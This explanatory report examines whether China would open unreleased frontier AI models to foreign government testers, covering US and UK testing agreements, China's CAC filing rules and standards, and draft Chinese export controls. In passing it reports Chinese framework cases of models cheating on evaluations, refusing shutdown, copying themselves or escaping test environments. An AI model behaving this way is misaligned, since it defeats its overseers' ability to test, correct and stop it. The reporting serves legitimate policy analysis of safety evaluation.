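# Would China open its unreleased AI models to foreign government testers?

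## Government testing before release, and China's place outside it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Since 2024, government scientists in the United States and Britain have tested some of these models before release, mostly to find out whether they could help someone attack computer networks or make a weapon. Companies take part voluntarily, and all those that have signed agreements with the American government are American. China has frontier developers too, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and its internet regulator requires public generative AI services to complete a filing before launch. But there is no publicly known arrangement under which a foreign government tests a Chinese model before its release. Whether China would accept one depends on its laws, its diplomacy, the interests of its companies and what the foreign testers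 ask for, since "access to a model" can mean several different things.

### What a government tester receives

The simplest form is hosted access. The model stays on the developer's computers, and the tester sends it tasks over a connection (an API), much as a paying customer would. The developer keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and can cut the connection at any time.

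Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, which limits what a tester can learn through ordinary hosted access. A refusal shows that the safeguards held on that attempt, but it reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. Developers frequently give testers a reduced-safeguard version, with refusals weakened or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American testing office. Some published scores also come from models tested without their usual safeguards. When American and British testers compared the hacking skills of several models in July 2026, they switched off the "system-level safeguards" (protections around the model, such as filters that block requests) on the closed American ones.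 The public versions keep those safeguards on, as UK AISI and CAISI noted in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

A developer can go further and hand over the model's weights. A tester who has them can run the model on its own machines, retrain it to remove its refusals, and keep its test questions hidden from the developer. But a thief could steal them from the tester, and a stolen copy works as well as the original, so weights are the most sensitive thing a developer could share. NIST's announcement does not mention any transfer of weights. As a less risky supplement, the developer can share technical documents on how it trained the model or what its own tests found, which help the tester decide where to look. Some tests also need a classified site because they use questions based on secret material, which testers could not send to a company's ordinary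 servers. The American agreements provide for such testing.

Testing before release differs from testing a public product, which anyone with an account can do. Public testers get only the version the company chose to sell, with the safeguards on and under the company's terms of use, and only after launch. The timing matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and which include several of the strongest Chinese models. A company can patch or withdraw a hosted product after launch, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied, so a test result can lead the developer of an open-weight model to hold something back only before release.

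### The American agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department's NIST, tests AI models for the US government. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release, continue testing them afterward, and do related research. Staff from other agencies may join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Microsoft said its work with the government would include building shared datasets and workflows for testing its models, Rozen and Soni reported for Reuters.

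By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST gives this total directly after a sentence that covers testing both before and after release, and does not break it down, so the number of pre-release tests could be much lower.

The arrangement changed on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which TechTarget (2026) lists as number 14409. Under the order, officials must build a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", the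 selected outsiders who get it early. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this access comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against cyberattack and insider threats.

The scheme is formally voluntary. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by a second law firm, Taft, quotes the order's disclaimer of any mandatory licensing or preclearance. TechTarget doubts that the scheme will be fully voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for federal contracts, which seems a fair worry. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS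 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). So it is unclear how the NSA's role under the order fits with the agreements that CAISI had already signed.

By late October, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could lead the administration to alter or mute findings, while others think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's budget is $10 million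 a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

On 24 November the office did ask for public comment on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps its users. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) None of this coverage mentions a company leaving its agreement. The American arrangement therefore now consists of voluntary agreements with five companies, run by an office with little money and no permanent head, and a second scheme whose text the White House had not released by September.

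### Britain's access

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also receives models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers, but it depends on companies that answer to another government. In a letter published in September 2026, it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. According to press reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until an American review was complete. Washington reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The same month, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology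 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain is a close ally whose institute runs joint tests with CAISI, yet a request from Washington still put its access in doubt. A Western tester seeking access to Chinese models would depend on Beijing in the same way, but without an alliance.

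### The international network

In December 2025, the group that links these institutes had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (UKTN, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*, 2025). China was not one of them. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Finlay (2026) was still using that name in July 2026 in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future.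 Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. Joining would not in itself open anyone's models to testers. In the network's founding mission statement, members undertook to align their approaches to research, testing and guidance and to share relevant results "as appropriate". Each institute gets access to particular models through its own deals with developers.

### CnAISDA, China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's version of an AI safety institute, launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit. The fullest account in English is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

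CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new agency. It includes Tsinghua University, where it has its listed address, along with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies with ties to government and industry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The latter is under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and has little previous connection to AI. CnAISDA's best-known figures are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

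It speaks for China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders claim official support. Singer and colleagues find the claim credible, but they call the exact relationship with the government unclear and suggest that the ambiguity is deliberate.

CnAISDA does not test frontier models, and as of June 2025 it showed few signs of taking on that role within China. Some of its members do run evaluations, both for political content that the Chinese government objects to and for dangers that Western institutes look for, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear.

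Nothing in this account suggests that CnAISDA could grant a foreign tester access to a Chinese model. It neither holds commercial developers' weights nor regulates those companies, and it includes universities, government-backed research centres and ministry research groups but no commercial developers. A foreign institute could agree on test methods with CnAISDA or ask it to pass on a request. To test the model itself, the institute would need the developer's cooperation and, very probably, the tacit or open consent of the Chinese state. This rests on a description from mid-2025, and CnAISDA may have gained duties since then.

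CnAISDA's structure as a coalition, rather than a single state agency, is probably not what keeps China out of the international network. Singer and colleagues compare its structure to those of the Canadian and French institutes, and both countries are members.

### Whether a Chinese developer has ever opened an unreleased model

English-language searches found no record of a Chinese developer giving an unreleased model to a foreign government or multilateral tester. One may still have done so, because such dealings can be confidential and Chinese-language sources may contain evidence that English ones lack.

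The nearest case is Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI. The company launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights were due but after K3 had become a public product. The assessment does not mention any help from Moonshot. The testers ran only a selective set of cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted. They also seem to have had the public version, since they report that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code. Because those safeguards were permissive, the lack of a reduced-safeguard copy probably limited the testers less than it would have with an American model. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), UK AISI said it would put K3 through its usual open-weight tests only once the weights were public.

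Chinese developers do show unreleased models to some outsiders. DeepSeek gave domestic suppliers, including Huawei, early access to its V4 model but not American chipmakers such as Nvidia, two unnamed sources said in The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. This is weak evidence about safety testing, because chipmakers, unlike government testers, get early access so that models run well on their chips. It does show a leading Chinese company choosing domestic partners over foreign ones before release, although developers usually include American chipmakers.

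Foreign governments also have few published test results to read in place of access. A person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek has tested its models internally for "frontier risks" (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*, 2025), but the newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce the results of such tests.

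The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss methods. On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. His remarks, as reported in the Straits Times article *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), did not mention either side examining the other's models.

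## How China checks a model before it reaches the public

China examines AI services before launch. A company must complete a procedure called filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator for internet content and data, before it offers a chatbot or similar service to the mainland public. The CAC has processed hundreds of services this way, many times the number of evaluations that CAISI has reported. But the Chinese tests mainly check for illegal or politically unacceptable content, and a Western tester would learn little from them about whether a model could help someone break into a network or make a weapon.

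### Who has to file

The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other central regulators issued in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has an English text under the same title. Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and complete an "algorithm filing". This almost certainly covers a general-purpose chatbot open to anyone.

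Algorithm filing began in 2022, before the Interim Measures, with rules on the algorithms that recommend videos, news and products. In January 2023 a second set of rules extended it to companies that generate text, speech, images or video, and to the firms that supply them with the technology (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview for the law firm Han Kun). The CAC has since built a separate and more demanding filing for generative AI services, although Article 17 of the Interim Measures does not mention it by name. People usually mean this procedure when they say a Chinese model "has been filed", and "filing" refers to it from here on.

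A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model has a lighter duty than filing, called registration. For example, a travel agency whose trip-planning assistant sends questions to a filed model over an API registers the assistant with its local cyberspace office. Regulators mostly scrutinize the underlying model.

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, 446 of them that year, and local offices had registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC added 48 filings in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 72 in March and April, according to a later Digital Policy Alert notice. The total reached 988 on 30 June. Searches found no later total, but the CAC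 announced in July that seven services running directly on phones had completed filing, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

These figures count services, and very few of the 988 can be frontier models. But the system handled 240 filings in the first half of 2026, more than one a day, and officials could hardly keep up that pace if each model needed weeks of specialist testing.

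### From the company to the regulator

Suppose a company in Beijing has finished a text-only chatbot and wants to launch it in mainland China. It first tests the model by following *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote to support the Interim Measures. The company may run the assessment itself or hire a third-party agency. If it runs the assessment itself, three people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment, and the person in charge of checking legality.

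The report gives a result for each provision: "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". A company that misses a requirement can describe what it has tried and how it plans to comply. The report then concludes that the company partially meets the requirements. The document does not require the regulator to reject such an application.

The company next applies to the cyberspace office of its province or, in this case, of Beijing. The application normally includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for data labellers, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Local officials check the documents, generally question the model themselves through a test account, and pass the application to the national CAC for a decision. So the regulator does some testing, but the company produces most of the evidence.

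If the application succeeds, the company receives a filing number and the service appears on a public list. The CAC does not publish the assessment report or the model's results on the CAC's own questions. A foreign institute can therefore see that a model passed, but not by how much or on which questions.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for the decision. The 2022 rules for the older algorithm filing give officials 30 working days once the papers are complete. The average wait can't be calculated from the CAC's lists of filed services because they don't show when each company applied. Since two offices examine the application in turn, the process seems more likely to take months than weeks.

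The rules are less clear about later versions of a model. After an important update, the company must carry out another in-house assessment, but neither the 2024 document nor the standard that followed it defines how large a change requires a new filing. A developer might therefore be able to release a much stronger model through a service it has already filed, after only its own staff have checked it.

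### What the tests measure

Most of the 2024 requirements now also appear in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260 administers the standard, and its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, so some of the companies being tested helped write it. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard, which companies have no general legal duty to follow. But its introduction describes it as support for filing, registration and testing, and a company that ignored it would probably struggle to file.

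The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- **Violations of "socialist core values" (8 risks).** These include inciting people to subvert state power or divide the country, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, and spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods.
- **Discrimination (9 risks).** The grounds include ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender, age, occupation and health.
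- **Commercial violations (5 risks).** Examples are infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets.
- **Harm to other people's rights (7 risks).** These include damage to physical or mental health, defamation, and breaches of privacy.
- **Failure in sensitive services (2 risks).** A medical or financial service, for instance, may give answers that are badly wrong or of no help to the user.

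The company tests its training data and its model's answers against these risks. It also checks whether the model refuses the right questions.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
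| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | no more than 5% refused |

The company writes the questions itself. Its main bank must hold at least 2,000, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others, and the company must update it at least monthly. The refusal tests require two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second bank covers China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore cannot pass by training its model to refuse every question about Chinese politics, because the model must answer some of them acceptably.

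The main text requires the 90% mark for answers and forbids using any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". But the sample sizes, the two refusal marks, and the 96% and 98% marks for training data are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The English translators of the 2025 standard, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

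### The numbers applied to one model

Suppose the Beijing company trained its chatbot on 50 million documents. Its staff read 4,000 of them, of which at most 160 may have unacceptable content. Software then scans at least 5 million documents and may flag up to 100,000. Next, staff put 1,000 questions to the model, and up to 100 of the answers may be unacceptable. Software judges a sample of the same size, with the same limit. The model must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer.

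All these marks are averages over many kinds of risk, so a chatbot could meet them while failing every question on one subject. For example, it might handle everything properly except incitement to separatism, where it always gives an unacceptable answer. If the company's question banks are at their minimum sizes, a sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 25 on separatism. The chatbot would fail all of them and still score about 97.5%. About 12 of the 300 questions in the refusal test would also concern separatism. The chatbot would answer all 12 and still refuse about 96% of the sample, just above the pass mark. Chinese officials would surely not accept such a chatbot, and their own questions would probably expose it.

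This matters more for dangerous capabilities than for offensive content. A chatbot that gives a rude or false answer one time in ten may be tolerable, because each answer does limited harm. But a model that can design a working attack on a power grid can do serious harm by complying once, even if it refuses every other request.

### What the filing leaves out

The Chinese procedure starts from the answers an ordinary user might see, and it counts a refusal as a success even if the model could have done what was asked. Western testers want to know what a model could do without its refusals, so they often need a version with reduced safeguards. That version would fail the Chinese refusal test because it is built to refuse less.

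Some of the 31 risks are close to the Western concerns. A company could include a question about making poison in its question bank under "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", and a question about bombs under the promotion of terrorism. But these questions would test whether the model gives a forbidden answer, not how much the answer helps someone who already has some training, which is what a biological-weapons evaluation is meant to measure.

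The standard requires companies to audit their code, look for backdoors in the model (planted behaviour that someone can trigger later), and watch for attacks hidden in users' input. These checks protect the service and its users from outsiders, but they do not measure the harm that the model itself could do to other people's systems. The many consumer rules do not measure it either. For example, users must be able to stop the company from training on what they type, and should need no more than four clicks to reach that setting.

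In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that AI could write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks. The 2025 standard, which now supports filing, has no such passage and so addresses catastrophic misuse less than the 2024 document did.

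Another rule in the standard could make outside testing harder. Providers must detect illegal or "unhealthy" input and announce that they will take measures such as suspending users who repeatedly enter it. A foreign tester who probed the public version with dangerous requests could lose their account. The developer could exempt testers whose access was agreed in advance.

### Framework 3.0 and the missing risks

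Chinese officials discuss the dangers that the filing process omits at length in a different document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the committee released on 14 September under the CAC's guidance. In the preface, the drafters warn that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more capable. They also describe signs that AI is starting to improve itself, and call for vigilance about whether its development could escape human prediction and control. "Preventing loss of control" is one of the framework's principles. One appendix sets out how to grade AI risks, and another covers the risks of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

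The framework also recognises that advanced AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters reporting. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, notes that the framework discusses real cases in which models cheated on evaluations or refused to shut down, and sorts risks into five levels. On paper, the Chinese list of dangers includes most of those on a Western list.

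It is also much longer. The same commentary lists threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and loss of cultural diversity among the framework's risks, and adds that the drafters count supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. A Western government that offered to test Chinese models for safety would be dealing with officials whose own safety framework treats some Western policies as a hazard.

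The larger limitation is that the framework is not mandatory, as Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, agreed in a state television interview republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise a company. That may give it some practical force, since companies depend on the CAC for their filings, but a developer can legally launch a model without ever testing it for hacking ability.

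Chinese officials do not claim that the tests are complete. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needs regular, professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. 央广网, the national radio broadcaster's website, reported his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Companies and regulators already do part of this through filing. Third-party verification is the part most relevant to foreign testing, since it would create a group of professional outside testers, though presumably Chinese ones.

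The framework could still lead to binding rules. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the previous version brought together influential state-linked technical bodies, leading laboratories, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei, and they thought it might become a foundation for later policy. A year later, the 3.0 edition is still guidance, so the framework has not yet become an enforceable test for the most serious risks.

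### What the rules mean for a foreign tester

**A model that is not offered to the mainland public falls outside the procedure.** Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. The article expressly excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this as an exclusion for research and internal use. A developer that gave a foreign institute an account on an unreleased model would be serving one organisation abroad, so this should not require a filing. The developer could also run the foreign test while the Chinese procedure is still under way.

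Open-weight releases are harder to classify. The TC260 documents define a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive interface, an API "etc.", and downloadable weights are neither of the named examples. On a literal reading, a company could publish weights without filing, and the duty would fall on whoever used them to run a public service in China. Most leading developers have to file anyway because they also run public chatbots, but that filing may not cover the public release of the weights, which matters most to a foreign government.

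**These rules do not expressly permit or forbid foreign testers.** The Interim Measures contain no article on testers' nationality. TC260's 2024 document lets a company hire "a third-party assessment agency" without requiring it to be Chinese, and the 2025 standard has no such requirement either. Article 6 of the Measures encourages international exchange and cooperation on generative AI on an equal and mutually beneficial basis, but it does not give anyone access to models. A separate article requires foreign investors in AI services to follow China's investment laws, but testing a model does not count as investing.

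A company would be unwise to take this silence as permission. Export controls on technology and rules on sending data abroad could still apply to a foreign test, especially if weights or sensitive data left the country. A developer that depends on the CAC for its next filing would almost certainly ask officials before letting a foreign government test its model, even if no rule required it. A foreign institute's results would not replace the Chinese assessment, because the CAC would still need a report on the 31 risks.

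**Officials who see a company's data or algorithms must keep its secrets.** Article 19 lets regulators inspect generative AI services. On request, a company must explain the source, size and types of its training data, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works, and must provide necessary technical and data support. People and institutions that take part in assessments or inspections must keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential and must not unlawfully pass them to others. Because the duty covers participating institutions as well as officials, it should also bind an outside agency that helps with the testing.

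Even if the CAC and CAISI agreed to exchange what each had learned about new models, Article 19's confidentiality duty would prevent Chinese officials from forwarding a developer's trade secrets without the developer's consent or some other lawful basis. State secrets would be much harder to share. The article binds only those who inspect or assess the service, so it leaves the developer free to share its own trade secrets with a foreign tester. Direct access would therefore be legally simpler than access through the regulator, at least under these Measures.

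Article 19 does not mention weights, and an ordinary filing consists mainly of documents and scored answers. Even a complete copy of what the CAC holds would therefore lack most of what a foreign institute needs to judge hacking or biological risks.

### Proposals to go further

Several proposals would bring Chinese rules closer to covering these risks, although none was in force when reported. The most concrete is a mandatory national standard for AI agent safety, which Outlook India reports is being drafted. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Unlike GB/T 45654, a mandatory standard would bind companies directly. However, it would apply only to agents, and the reporting does not say whether developers would have to run tests before release or send results to a regulator.

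The draft builds on an existing policy from the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry. Since May 2026 that policy has listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and called on developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance against frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. If the final standard included tests for that behaviour, Chinese evaluators would be measuring something that American and British testers also care about.

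A general AI law is further away. In July China's National Development and Reform Commission said it would speed up work on one, according to headlines in a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所, but the headlines give no details. Wang Zhiwei's call for regular professional testing is an official's opinion about what is missing, and is not part of any draft rule.

None of these proposals, as reported, would require a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group of trusted users and widens access only if tests go well. The closest measure is the regulatory "sandbox" in Framework 3.0, where companies can try out AI under supervision. According to OhmyNews, the framework provides for entry criteria in each sector and conditions under which participants are exempt from liability. China has also not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as the American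 developer Anthropic has advocated. Its officials prefer duties on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. No published rule yet extends outside testing to what malicious users could do with a frontier model.

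## Chinese export controls on frontier model technology

The CAC's filing rules don't stop a developer from sharing its own technology with foreigners, but China's export rules might. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. One part is a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. The other part took effect that day and requires companies to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40.

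### The catalogue before the draft

China sorts technology into three classes for export. According to JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, companies may export free technology once they have filed the contract, need a licence to export restricted technology, and may not export prohibited technology. The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export lists the two controlled classes, and any technology not listed counts as free. China first published the catalogue in 2001 and has revised it four times, most recently in 2025, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. The 2025 revision added battery-making methods, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* interprets this as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in them.

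AI entered the catalogue in August 2020, when the ministries restricted two technologies: systems that recommend content to people based on data about them, and AI interactive interfaces. The first Trump administration had just threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, and the change meant that a sale including the recommendation algorithm would need a Chinese licence. Both entries are still in force, according to *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), a legal guide on Mondaq, so developers have to check them whatever happens to the draft.

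Under China's export controls, a Chinese company can export technology by selling or licensing a patent, passing on a trade secret or providing a technical service. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N) points out in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that a company can export a model while keeping full ownership of it.

A separate law, the Export Control Law, governs military, nuclear and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It applies when a Chinese company gives a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation, even if nothing crosses the border. Announcement 48 belongs to the catalogue system instead. Before it appeared, officials were already examining transfers of core AI technology more closely, and not only changes of ownership, according to an April article by the law firm Han Kun, *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026).

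### The duty to register

The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that had begun by 16 October but were not complete. According to the ministry's questions and answers, which the technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a company must register when:

- it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad;
- it licenses the technology for use abroad;
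- the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign party; or
- MOFCOM expressly requires it to register for some other reason.

JT&N gives the licensing of model weights as an example of the second case. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and register through a MOFCOM website. On the form they state the recipient, the end use and the secrecy grade, among other things, and describe the circumstances of any export made without a contract. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, suggests that this last requirement may be aimed at open-source releases and at code that companies share within a corporate group.

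MOFCOM says it requires registration to learn how much demand there is for these exports and to guard against risks. Registration is not a licence, and accounts of the procedure describe no point at which officials approve or refuse a registered export. But it does warn officials of a deal before it happens, and MOFCOM could then stop the deal under Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, which lets the ministry, with the State Council's approval, temporarily prohibit or restrict the export of technologies outside the catalogue.

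None of the earlier revisions included an interim duty of this kind, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk believes Beijing is collecting data to make a better-informed decision on what to license.

### What the draft would control

By JT&N's count, six of the 23 AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted. The prohibited ones include AI that writes and alters malicious code, AI that assists cyberattacks, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would only be restricted, because both defenders and attackers use it. The restricted technologies also include designs for some advanced AI chips, computing clusters and voiceprint recognition.

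The restricted entry that matters most for frontier models covers the "core technology" of large models. It includes:

- the weights;
- key checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training;
- the underlying source code;
- the design of the architecture; and
- methods for making training more efficient and for speeding up the finished model.

A company that sent a foreign partner only its training code could therefore need a licence, even if the weights never left China.

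Agents have their own restricted entry with numerical tests. An agent would be covered if, for example, it could split a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing the work and 90% success on the subtasks. It would also be covered if it could choose among 200 or more outside tools with at least 90% accuracy and succeed at least 90% of the time when combining three or more. The Chinese magazine South Wind Window lists these figures in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). Many frontier models now do this sort of work, so a model too small to count as a large model might still be covered as an agent.

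### The three tests for a large model

The draft sets three tests for the core-technology entry: at least 10^26 computing operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or a capability at the "global leading level", which a note defines as ranking in the world's top ten.

Press accounts disagree about how these tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the proposal would restrict models that were trained on "important data", a legal class of sensitive information, and that also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten place. On that reading, a developer that used no important data could export a model of any size.

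That is almost certainly a misreading. JT&N, which lists the draft's annex among its sources, describes the three tests as alternatives and places important data in a separate entry with its own exceptions. It adds that a model that qualifies for one of those exceptions could still fall under the core-technology entry, which would be impossible if the draft had a single test requiring both important data and size. ChinaTalk, which quotes from the Chinese text, and South Wind Window also say that meeting any one of the three tests is enough.

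No Chinese model is known to have come close to the threshold of 10^26 training operations, which is also used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's law SB 53. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk.

Part of the gap comes from how Chinese companies design their models. Many use a "mixture of experts", which divides the network into sections and activates only a few of them for each piece of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for every active parameter and every token (a word or part of one) in the training text. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, going by its name, 95 billion are active at a time. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for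 illustration:

6 × 95 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 operations

If all 2.4 trillion parameters had been active, the same training text would have required about 5.8 × 10^26 operations, well over the limit.

The parameter test catches the models that the computing test misses. As of October, four Chinese models had passed the limit of 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and the Alibaba model in the example above. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, had not. More will probably follow, since Alibaba said in September that it plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But a company could choose to keep a model just under the limit, as ChinaTalk notes.

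The rank test is much vaguer. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, and its criteria include overall performance, specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. The draft does not name a ranking body. Rankings often disagree, and a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough. The usage criterion could even cover a popular but fairly weak model.

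An unreleased model normally has no public ranking. Before release, a developer would probably have to rely on the computing and size tests, so a very capable model with 1.9 trillion parameters could fall outside the core-technology entry until people outside the company ranked it. MOFCOM could prevent this by counting a developer's internal scores, but the accounts of the draft do not mention that.

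### Models trained on sensitive data

Under Chinese law, important data is information whose leakage could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, and core data is a smaller, more strictly protected class. The draft would prohibit the export of large models that provide services after training on China's core data, and restrict the export of those trained on its important data. Neither entry depends on the model's size.

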